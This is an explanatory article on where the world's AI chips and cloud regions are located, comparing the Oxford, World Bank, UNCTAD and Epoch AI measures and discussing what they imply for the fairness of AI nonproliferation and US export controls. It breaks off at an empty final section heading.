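# Where AI computing power is located, and what this shows about the fairness of AI nonproliferation

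## What AI nonproliferation is, and why the location of chips matters to its fairness

AI nonproliferation means limiting which states or groups can obtain advanced artificial intelligence, the files that hold a trained AI model, or the specialized chips used to build and run it. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and both raise the same long-running dispute about fairness, because the countries that write the limits tend to be the ones that already have the technology. Since 2023, several research groups have measured where the world's AI chips are and found most of the capacity in the United States, a smaller share in China, and very little in most poorer countries. Critics and supporters of nonproliferation both cite these figures, but how much the figures can prove depends largely on what counts as "having" AI chips.

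### Compute, and the several ways of having it

In AI, "compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. An AI chip is a processor suited to AI work, usually an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips build a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

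Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to inference, which means running trained models, and Amazon's cloud business put the share at 90% for its own compute. So a country can have enough chips to serve a model to its citizens but far too few to train one.

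Most developers don't own a large stock of chips. They rent them over the internet from a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies (outside China, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Renting makes it unclear who "has" the chips. Suppose a US company runs a data center in Malaysia, and a firm in Kenya rents the chips there to train a model. Malaysia is the host, the US company is the operator, and the Kenyan firm is the user. The US company may also own the chips, or it may lease them from an investor elsewhere. Malaysia can tax the site, inspect it or cut its power. The operator can shut the customer out at any moment because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever possesses a chip decides who can send it instructions and can even unplug it. The Kenyan firm gets a trained model, which may be worth more than what Malaysia or the operator gets. A researcher would credit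 these chips to Malaysia if counting by host, to the United States if counting by operator, and to Kenya if counting by user.

Real arrangements are at least as complicated. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese hyperscaler Alibaba at a YTL group data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A map of data centers would count those chips as Malaysian compute.

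### Why governments reach for the chips

Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Its appeal is that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than AI's other ingredients. Anyone can copy a dataset, a published algorithm or a leaked model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

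Computing power is detectable because frontier AI requires large facilities. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one customer is using a chip, no one else can. It can be quantified mostly by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed. Analysts use the same method to convert a mix of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same rated performance. The supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

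Some of this is weaker than it sounds. Satellites can locate a data center but can't show what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that access to chips can't be restricted the way access to uranium can. Reactors and bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers may catch up in time, and better algorithms get more out of worse hardware. Sastry and colleagues, who favor the uranium comparison, concede that chips emit no radiation that port scanners could detect, and that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with moderate skill can use the model without training one themselves.

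These objections cast doubt on whether access to the technology can be restricted permanently. They cast much less doubt on the claim that matters for fairness, which is that a handful of governments can decide, for now, which countries get the newest chips. Sastry and colleagues also see a problem that could arise without any ill will. Policymakers might reasonably prefer chips to go to states that can guard them against theft and misuse. More developed countries tend to be better able to do this, so a rule that doesn't mention poverty would still deny compute mostly to poor countries.

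### Three forms of AI nonproliferation

People use the one word for policies that differ a lot in whom they burden.

*Denial to rogue actors.* *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Wang, proposes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from "terrorist groups and small pariah states". It would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium: sellers would apply for a license naming the chips and the recipient, officials would inspect data centers, and the chips could report their location and switch off if someone moved them into an unauthorized country. Developers would guard model weights against theft and build safeguards into the systems they offer the public. To restrain rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on mutual threats of sabotage, because they think security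 against the most capable states is implausible.

This form of nonproliferation sounds hard to object to because nearly every government wants terrorists kept out, but somebody has to decide which states are pariahs. A system that tracks every chip can also be used for more than keeping chips from terrorists and pariah states. The paper illustrates enforcement with a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state.

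The United States has tried limits that differ by country. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most relevant chips to Chinese organizations. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended this approach to most of the world but which the government never enforced. The rule lifted restrictions on chip sales to 18 allies and partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*. The White House announcement, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

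A new rule of November 16, 2026 formally scraps it and sets different limits, described in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Suppliers need a license for any data center, anywhere, that serves companies headquartered in China or another country on a US list, once the computing power exceeds the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The list consists of the more than 20 countries under US arms embargo, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's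 official journal.

Under this rule, a decision in Washington can determine who the customers are for data centers built and powered in Malaysia. The country has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The minister was also asking Washington what the rule meant for data centers that sell services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Projects that count on demand from Chinese firms may be at risk, according to Mustaffa (*'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026).

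The third possibility is a treaty under which no country, including the United States, may train AI beyond a certain point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. It measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty would forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, at a cost of about $15,000 at the cloud price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect a university laboratory in almost any country.

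On paper this is the most equal arrangement, though perhaps less so in practice. The draft accepts that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, and a state that did most of its training before the cutoff would presumably keep much of the benefit. The arrangement also can't work unless inspectors know where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines first how to locate AI compute, then how to check what known compute is used for. The report also says that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very good security preserve the American lead. Some people who work on a common limit therefore see country-by-country limits as a possible substitute.

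### The nuclear bargain and the charge of discrimination

The model for AI nonproliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists as the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The treaty's text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, without naming which states qualify.

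Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties except the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with regard for the needs of developing areas. Article VI obliges every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament and an end to the arms race.

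Many states call this discriminatory and can cite much of the text in support. An arbitrary date separates the two classes. Only the states without weapons must accept inspections. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline, while the ban on new nuclear states applies at once. Each of the five nuclear states can veto amendments. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which left the non-nuclear states without a renewal date to bargain over. India, which never signed, has long objected that the treaty divides the world into haves and have-nots.

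An unequal treaty can still be worth signing for the weaker party. States joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by consent and can withdraw on three months' notice, and a country without nuclear weapons has good reason to want fewer neighbors with them. Sastry and colleagues partly credit the treaty regime for the low rate of proliferation since 1945 and the absence of nuclear terrorism.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the equivalent charge about AI, arguing that security through scarcity amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South. (Global South is a loose name for developing countries. Some writers include China, but the argument works better without it, since China has its own hyperscalers.) The paper particularly blames compute thresholds, which it sees as a barrier that pushes local developers to depend on foreign services. That criticism doesn't fit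 every threshold. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26 operations, and few start-ups in poor countries were close to a training run that size, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost at least $100 million. The complaint is stronger against export licenses, or against a treaty threshold ten thousand times lower.

Other critics care more about who writes the rules. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western nations and corporations dominate the process and often sideline everyone else's priorities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could leave the Global South with verification systems it "can use but cannot govern". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) adds the practical point that a regime has to be global to work, because bad actors can move.

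In some ways the charge of unfairness is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Malaysia never signed the American rule of November 2026, has no vote on amending it, and received no counterpart to Article IV or Article VI in exchange. Peaceful use is also harder to separate from harmful use. Uranium enriched for a power reactor won't make a bomb, but AI chips have no equivalent low grade. The same H100 could help a hacker or a hospital, so denying it prevents both uses. The charge is weaker in that chips, unlike warheads, can be rented. The Kenyan firm can rent them in Johor, which reduces the inequality for as long as the rental market stays open to it.

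Much of the argument over whether an unequal rule can be justified depends on three factual questions, though no count of chips will settle it. The first is who has compute, which may depend on whether researchers count by host, owner, operator or user. The second is who controls it, meaning who could cut others off. The third, and hardest, is whether restrictions caused the gap in compute. Sastry and colleagues list other possible causes, including a shortage of trained specialists, weak infrastructure and a lack of local datasets. If countries that were never restricted have just as few chips as those that were, nonproliferation can't be the main reason the unrestricted countries lack chips, though it might still stop them from catching up.

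## The Oxford counts of cloud regions: Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

The most widely repeated account of who has AI compute comes from Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins, researchers linked to the Oxford Internet Institute. They counted cloud regions by host country in October 2023 and again at the end of 2024. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centers in one area from which a cloud company rents out computing. Customers renting AI chips have to choose a region.

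*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) reported the first count. It covered six hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. The researchers checked the companies' websites and customer interfaces to see which of five Nvidia chips each cloud region offered. Three were successive flagships, the V100 of 2017, the A100 of 2020 and the H100, then the newest. No region offered the other two, the A800 and H800, which were versions Nvidia made for China to get around US export limits before Washington extended the limits to them.

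These counts cover the "public cloud", meaning computing that any paying customer can rent. The term has nothing to do with government. Since cloud companies keep their chip numbers secret, the team also interviewed five researchers, three people from hyperscalers and two from policy. None of the ten could or would give a figure.

### The count of October 2023

The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent at least one of the Nvidia chips in 101 of those regions, spread over 30 countries. China had 27 of these AI regions, the United States 22, and all other countries together 52. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

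Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip available in their cloud regions. Countries with at least one region offering A100s or H100s are in the Compute North, because those chips suit training. Countries with only V100s are in the Compute South, since V100s are slow for training but good enough for inference. All other countries are in the Compute Desert. India had A100s in one region and the United States had them in 18, so both are in the North. Brazil and South Africa each had one region with V100s and are in the South. Taiwan is also in the South, even though the chip manufacturer TSMC is based there. Kenya had no cloud region and is in the Desert. The North has 17 members, including China and the United States, and the South has 13.

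The paper states that the distribution of compute follows the distribution of wealth, as the labels suggest. It places every Compute North country except India in the Global North, and every Compute South country except Switzerland in the Global South. It also places all the world's lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the Compute Desert.

The paper's country table doesn't fully support this. India, with about 1.4 billion people, is a lower-middle-income country by the World Bank's classification, yet it is in the Compute North, not the Desert. Taiwan is hard to count as part of the Global South, because the International Monetary Fund classes it as an advanced economy. China is a further exception if the Global South includes it. Some rich countries are also in the Desert. Norway, Finland, Belgium, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all had ordinary cloud regions with none of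 the five chips. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which reports the same 2023 data, counts only 17 of the organization's mostly rich members as hosting any public cloud AI compute, which leaves 21 without.

So some rich countries had no AI regions, but India was the only lower-middle-income or low-income country that had any. The lack of AI regions in poorer countries is the part of this finding that matters most for the argument about fairness.

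The paper also contains smaller errors. The text calls the United States the only country with more A100 regions than V100 regions, but Israel, Italy and Sweden each had one A100 region and no V100 region. The text puts the number of AI regions in Latin America at five, but the table lists six. The table's total for the European Union is 11, but the rows for its member states add up to nine (including Switzerland, Norway and Turkey gives 11). These errors don't change the broad picture, but the country rows are safer to quote than the sentences about them.

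### Why the newest chips were in the United States

Lehdonvirta and colleagues point to US export controls in China's case. The controls never covered the V100, but they blocked sales of the H100 from its launch and of the A100 after Chinese cloud companies had already bought some. The researchers conclude that the restrictions appear to have worked.

The counts are weak evidence that export controls have held back China's public clouds. China had no H100 regions, but neither did 27 other countries with AI regions. The A100 gives a better comparison. It was available in 18 of 22 AI regions in the United States, 9 of 27 in China (a third) and 21 of 52 in the rest of the world (40%), so China's clouds were only slightly more dated than those outside the United States. Arguably, China should be compared with other countries that have large AI industries. The controls look more effective on that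 comparison, since Japan had A100s in three of its four AI regions and Britain in both of its two, but these numbers are tiny. The census would also miss any smuggled chips, which one interviewee reasoned were probably in private clusters, because a public cloud that openly offered them would put its other business with Nvidia at risk.

The paper also notes that Russia and Iran, both under Western sanctions, had no AI regions from the six companies. Well over a hundred countries without such sanctions also had none.

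The researchers note that export controls on China can't explain why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s, and they offer two main explanations. The first is that Nvidia is American and its distribution is strongest at home, so new chips reach other markets later. The second is that the first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their best chips there. Large clusters are cheaper to run in a few places than in many, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to American regions with little loss of performance. Demand in other countries therefore didn't necessarily lead to data centers in those countries.

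A voice assistant that runs on a distant server responds with a noticeable delay, so cloud companies have a reason to put inference chips near users. That would explain why V100s were spread more evenly than A100s. Laws and politics can also keep training local. One interviewee spoke of European organizations that needed to train large models on data that couldn't leave Europe.

Under either explanation, nonproliferation policy did not create the gap. If the cause is slow diffusion, the gap should shrink by itself as chips spread, but if it is economies of scale, the gap could last for decades, as it has in other industries that cluster in a few places.

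### Hosting as a source of power

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the location of chips matters, even though a Kenyan firm can rent chips in Virginia, because a state can enforce its laws most easily on its own soil. A developer training a model in the cloud has to bring its code and data to a data center, and the host state can order checks at that point. A Compute North country could require developers to pass an audit before training starts, and so influence which systems reach the world market. A Compute South country could decide which finished systems run on local chips. A country in the Desert depends on services that foreigners both build and run under foreign law. Rich Desert countries can make up for this with diplomacy or by buying their own machines, but poor ones mostly can't.

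This argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the team's own explanation of the map. If developers can easily send training jobs abroad, they may respond to a strict audit in Sweden or India by moving to a country without one. The power to regulate training matters much only where something ties the work to a place, such as data that can't leave or a cluster with no equal elsewhere. Inference is harder to move, so control over deployment, which the Compute South also has, may be more dependable.

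The host country also shares its power over data centers with the operator's home government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, and China's National Intelligence Law may have similar reach. The first study left this issue for later work. The US rule of November 2026 on data centers that serve Chinese companies goes further.

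### What a count of regions misses

The count's largest weakness is that a region with a few racks of A100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands of the chips. Interviewees said some regions had so few chips that only a limited number of customers could use them. They generally expected American regions to hold more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. If they were right, a count of chips would show a larger American lead. China's 27 regions to America's 22 therefore do not show that China was ahead.

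The census also left out Google's TPUs, for what the paper calls logistical reasons, although they probably made up a significant fraction of all AI compute. It excluded private clusters, such as the one for which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg announced 340,000 H100s and A100s, and government supercomputers. Finland, for example, is in the Compute Desert even though the town of Kajaani hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs made by Nvidia's competitor AMD. The study found only that six companies had none of five chips for hire in Compute Deserts, but TIME described these deserts as areas with no GPUs for hire at all.

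The line between training and inference chips also moves over time. The V100, for example, was Nvidia's flagship until 2020. A country can drop from North to South without losing any chips if researchers update the list. If they don't update it, a country can join the North by receiving chips that the leading developers no longer want.

### The second count, at the end of 2024

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, repeated the count with three European companies added, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine providers represented about 70% of the global market. This time the study also recorded who made the chips, including makers other than Nvidia. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results, shown below beside the earlier ones. The EU figure for 2023 is the sum of the member states' figures.

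| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training-grade chips | 17 | 24 |
| AI regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI regions in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

Some of the increase in the table must be real growth, but the EU can hardly have tripled its AI regions in 14 months. The three new providers account for at most six AI regions, and the longer list of chips probably explains much of the rest.

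South Africa had one region with V100s in 2023. A year or so later it had four AI regions, two of them suited to training, according to iAfrica. That looks like diffusion. But Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had one V100 region in 2023, were no longer on the list, so they moved from the Compute South to the Compute Desert while the global total rose. Brazil was the only South American country left. Either the cloud companies withdrew the old chips or the second census classified them differently.

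The second study distinguishes three ways for a country to be "sovereign" over compute. It can have AI data centers on its territory, its own companies can run them, or its own companies can supply the chips inside. South Africa is sovereign only in the first sense, since American companies own three of its four AI regions and a Chinese company owns the fourth. France, the home of OVHcloud, can be sovereign in the first two senses but still depends on foreign chips. Only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, and China still relies heavily on Nvidia. All but three of the 19 AI regions that Chinese companies ran abroad used Nvidia chips.

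That last figure comes from a New York Times report of June 2025, reprinted by the NZ Herald, which also counts AI regions by operator. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. So although 33 countries hosted AI regions, all the operators were American, Chinese or European. Of the American-run regions, 63 were outside the United States. The country totals put 84 AI regions outside the United States and China. European companies ran at most six of these, so American or Chinese companies ran at least 78.

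The researchers' choice of companies produced part of this result. They picked three American, three Chinese and three European providers, so an Indian or Korean cloud company would not have been counted, no matter how many chips it had. ITPro quotes their warning that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. The Times claims that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that others use for AI work. This claim is therefore better supported for the nine companies than for the whole world.

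Each kind of dependence also exposes a country to a different threat. An operator can cut off a customer immediately, while a chip maker's home government can block future shipments, but chips already installed keep working.

### Thirty-two, thirty-three or thirty-four countries

The Times put the number of countries with AI data centers at 32, and the ITU, a United Nations agency, repeated that figure in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The paper's number is 33. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 2023 census listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China because of its partly separate legal system; counting them together gives 32. Deloitte quotes the Oxford Internet Institute for a third figure, 34, which has no obvious explanation. In all three counts, about one country in six has AI regions.

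Of the 33, 24 had chips fit for training and nine had only inference chips, so describing all 33 as able to build advanced AI is a more serious mistake.

Companies in Compute Desert countries can still rent compute abroad. The Times described Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages on chips it rents outside Africa. Its staff fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Kenya was not among the countries that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given open access to chips. This could have made it harder for Kenya to catch up, but it can't be why Kenya had no AI regions in October 2023, more than a year before the rule.

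### The OECD's version

The OECD now runs an automated version of the Oxford count, using the method set out in its working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It queries the providers' systems directly and counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region, so its totals aren't comparable with the earlier totals of 101 and 132. It has added TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. For now it covers seven providers, with Huawei, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave to follow. The count still doesn't show how many chips a zone contains. Its top tier, for chips capable of training, ranges from Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, to its far faster B300, so a country whose clouds offer only A100s ranks level with one that has the latest chips.

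S&P Global (2026) counted 16 cloud regions in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, up from seven in 2021. It also reported that Oracle plans one region in Kenya and two in Morocco. Those would be the first public cloud regions in Africa outside South Africa. Kenya would then leave the Compute Desert if Oracle installed AI chips there and the OECD had added Oracle to its count by then.

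## UNCTAD's report and the datasets of chips and data centers

The Oxford team counted the places where customers can rent AI chips but couldn't find out how many chips each place holds. Other researchers have tried to measure how much computing power there is, using supercomputer rankings, chip sales, customs records or the money invested in data centers. They agree that the United States is far ahead, but their figures for its share range from a third to more than three quarters. Their figures for China vary proportionally more, from 2% to 15%.

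### Supercomputers as a stand-in for AI compute

The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, uses supercomputers to compare countries' computing power. It finds that the United States has about a third of the world's top 500 supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance. China comes second with 80 machines, which together have less than a tenth of the performance of the American ones. Few developing countries have powerful supercomputers or large data centers, apart from Brazil, China, India and Russia.

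The report also found that 118 countries are absent from the major AI governance initiatives, and it proposes a shared global facility to widen access to compute. Poorer countries could use the facility's compute, but they would not own it, and most would not host it. The facility would still have to buy chips, most likely from an American designer and under American export rules.

UNCTAD didn't count the supercomputers itself. It took the numbers from the June 2024 edition of TOP500, a ranking that appears twice a year, and TOP500 is a weak guide to AI compute. Listing is voluntary, since the owner of a machine has to run a benchmark called Linpack and send in the score. China's entries fell from 80 in June 2024 to 47 a year later and 18 in November 2026, which put it seventh by number of machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*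 (2026). China can hardly have lost three quarters of its computing power in that time. Older machines drop off the list as faster ones join, and Chinese owners seem to have submitted few replacements. One that they did submit, LineShine in Shenzhen, has been the fastest machine on the list since June 2026, at 2.198 exaflops. (An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second.)

Linpack is also the wrong test for AI because it measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations in high-precision arithmetic, whereas AI models run well on the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips do fastest. The American machine El Capitan is second on the main list with 1.809 exaflops. On a mixed-precision test that is closer to AI work, it reaches 16.7 exaflops, and the next two machines are also American, as the Russian publisher Открытые системы reported in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует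 в рейтинге Top500* (2026).

Few companies submit their AI clusters to the ranking, which probably matters more than either of these problems. The top five machines in November 2026 are all in public laboratories or computing centers. They don't include Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. It is the largest AI data center in the world according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this to AI data centers, which are absorbing the new hardware. The ranking therefore misses much of the compute that companies have built, and most of those companies are American.

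### China and the rest of the developing world

UNCTAD counts China as a developing country, which greatly changes the share attributed to developing countries. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital progress, groups the supercomputers in the June 2025 TOP500 list by country income. Low-income and middle-income countries, including China, had 14% of the machines and 3% of the performance. China alone had 9% of the machines and 2% of the performance, though the World Bank thinks China's share of performance is probably higher. Without China, the others had about 4% of the machines and 1% of the performance. If the "Global South" includes China, a claim about its share is therefore mostly about China.

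India is another large exception. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output, but 1% of the computing performance on the TOP500 list. No machine on the list is in sub-Saharan Africa or in any low-income country.

The comparison with economic output is more useful for an argument about fairness, because we wouldn't expect a poor country to own as many supercomputers per person as a rich one. If compute were proportional to economic output, these countries would have about 15 times as much as they do. But spending on compute may rise faster than income, as spending on private jets does.

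The gap is much smaller for ordinary data centers. The World Bank also looked at co-location centers, where companies rent space for their own servers. Low-income and middle-income countries other than China have 16% of this capacity, measured in megawatts, and 19% of world output. Low-income countries alone have less than 0.1% of the capacity, and the figures exclude data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves. Even so, middle-income countries seem able to build and power data centers roughly in line with their incomes, but they lack the most advanced equipment to put inside.

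A country that lacks computing power could in principle rent it from abroad. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost none. The trade data omit small flows between pairs of countries, and the exports they record equal only 4% of the revenue of the three big cloud companies. Still, they contain no evidence that poor countries rent abroad the computing power they lack at home.

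The World Bank's explanations are mainly economic. A leading Nvidia chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, electricity is often unreliable, and local demand is small. Political instability, economic uncertainty and unpredictable regulation deter foreign investors, and trained engineers leave for richer countries. The Bank mentions export controls mostly in connection with China.

### Epoch AI's three datasets

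Epoch AI's data are more useful for judging fairness because they cover AI chips specifically. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the first dataset, a list of AI clusters. For each cluster, the researchers record the country, the owner, the users, the type and number of chips, and how certain they are that it exists. Where nobody has published a chip count, they often estimate one from the site's power supply. Epoch AI reported that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the clusters' total performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares.

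The list covers only part of the world's clusters, and China's are especially hard to find, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the data treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Pilz and colleagues also warn that a cluster's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. The entry for a planned cluster in Abilene, Texas lists Oracle as the owner, but according to the notes, Oracle was expected to lease the cluster from another firm and lease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All of these companies are American, so the national totals are the same whichever company is counted.

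The second dataset, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers who owns AI chips. Researchers estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, convert them into H100-equivalents, and divide them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch's own study of large data centers. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

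This dataset counts chips by owner, so a chip that Microsoft installs in Malaysia counts as Microsoft's. The 71% therefore doesn't measure how much compute is on American soil. It also doesn't measure who uses the compute, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they work with. The dataset converts chips into H100-equivalents using each chip's highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which may overstate the performance of some chips and understate that of others.

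In October 2026 Epoch AI published a third measure, which uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, rich and poor.

A Taiwanese news article, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the finished chips ship from there. It also puts the US share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026, which would mean that the American lead is still growing. The article wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, which is a reason for some caution about the 78% figure. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share by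 performance is lower because many of its chips are less powerful, partly as a result of export controls.

The three datasets put China's share at 15%, 5% and 10%. Some of the difference comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. Epoch AI estimates that these made up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though the range is wide. Adding them brings the ownership figure to about 8%, close to the 10% from customs records. The 15% figure is older, and Epoch thinks China's share has fallen over time. Customs records are also incomplete. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. China's true share could be from about 5% to 15%, and counting the chips that Chinese companies rent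 abroad would raise it.

### How the measures compare

The table compares the main results. The first two rows show counts as percentages, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | All others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% | 64% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Number of TOP500 machines | November 2026 | 33% | 4% | 64% | Xinhua |
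| TOP500 performance | June 2025 | About 50% | 2% | About 48% | World Bank |
| Co-location capacity | June 2025 | Nearly 40% | 7% | About 54% | World Bank |
| AI cluster performance | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by nationality of owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| AI compute by destination | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Epoch AI |

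The American share is highest in the three rows that measure AI chips by performance, and lowest in the rows that count regions or machines regardless of their size.

Even a count of data centers depends on how they are defined. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the United States had 5,427 data centers in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. The World Bank counts only co-location centers and gives the United States 26% of the world total and China 11%, a ratio of less than three to one.

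The European Union is the clearest example of how much the choice of measure matters. At the end of 2024 it had 27 cloud regions with AI chips, one more than the United States. A few months later, the United States and China together had about 90% of the performance in Epoch's list of clusters, which left about 10% for the EU and every other country. Even if the EU had all of that 10%, the United States would have more than seven times as much.

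Both results can be right, because the count of regions ignores their size and leaves out private clusters. By contrast, Europe looks strong on the TOP500 list. The World Bank attributes about a third of the listed performance to Europe and Central Asia, a wider area than the EU. Germany alone has 41 machines on the list. Public research centers tend to submit their results.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A hospital that can't send patient data outside the EU benefits from having 27 regions to choose from. A European company that wants to train a model to compete with the best American ones needs a very large number of chips, and a wide choice of regions won't help it much.

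### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

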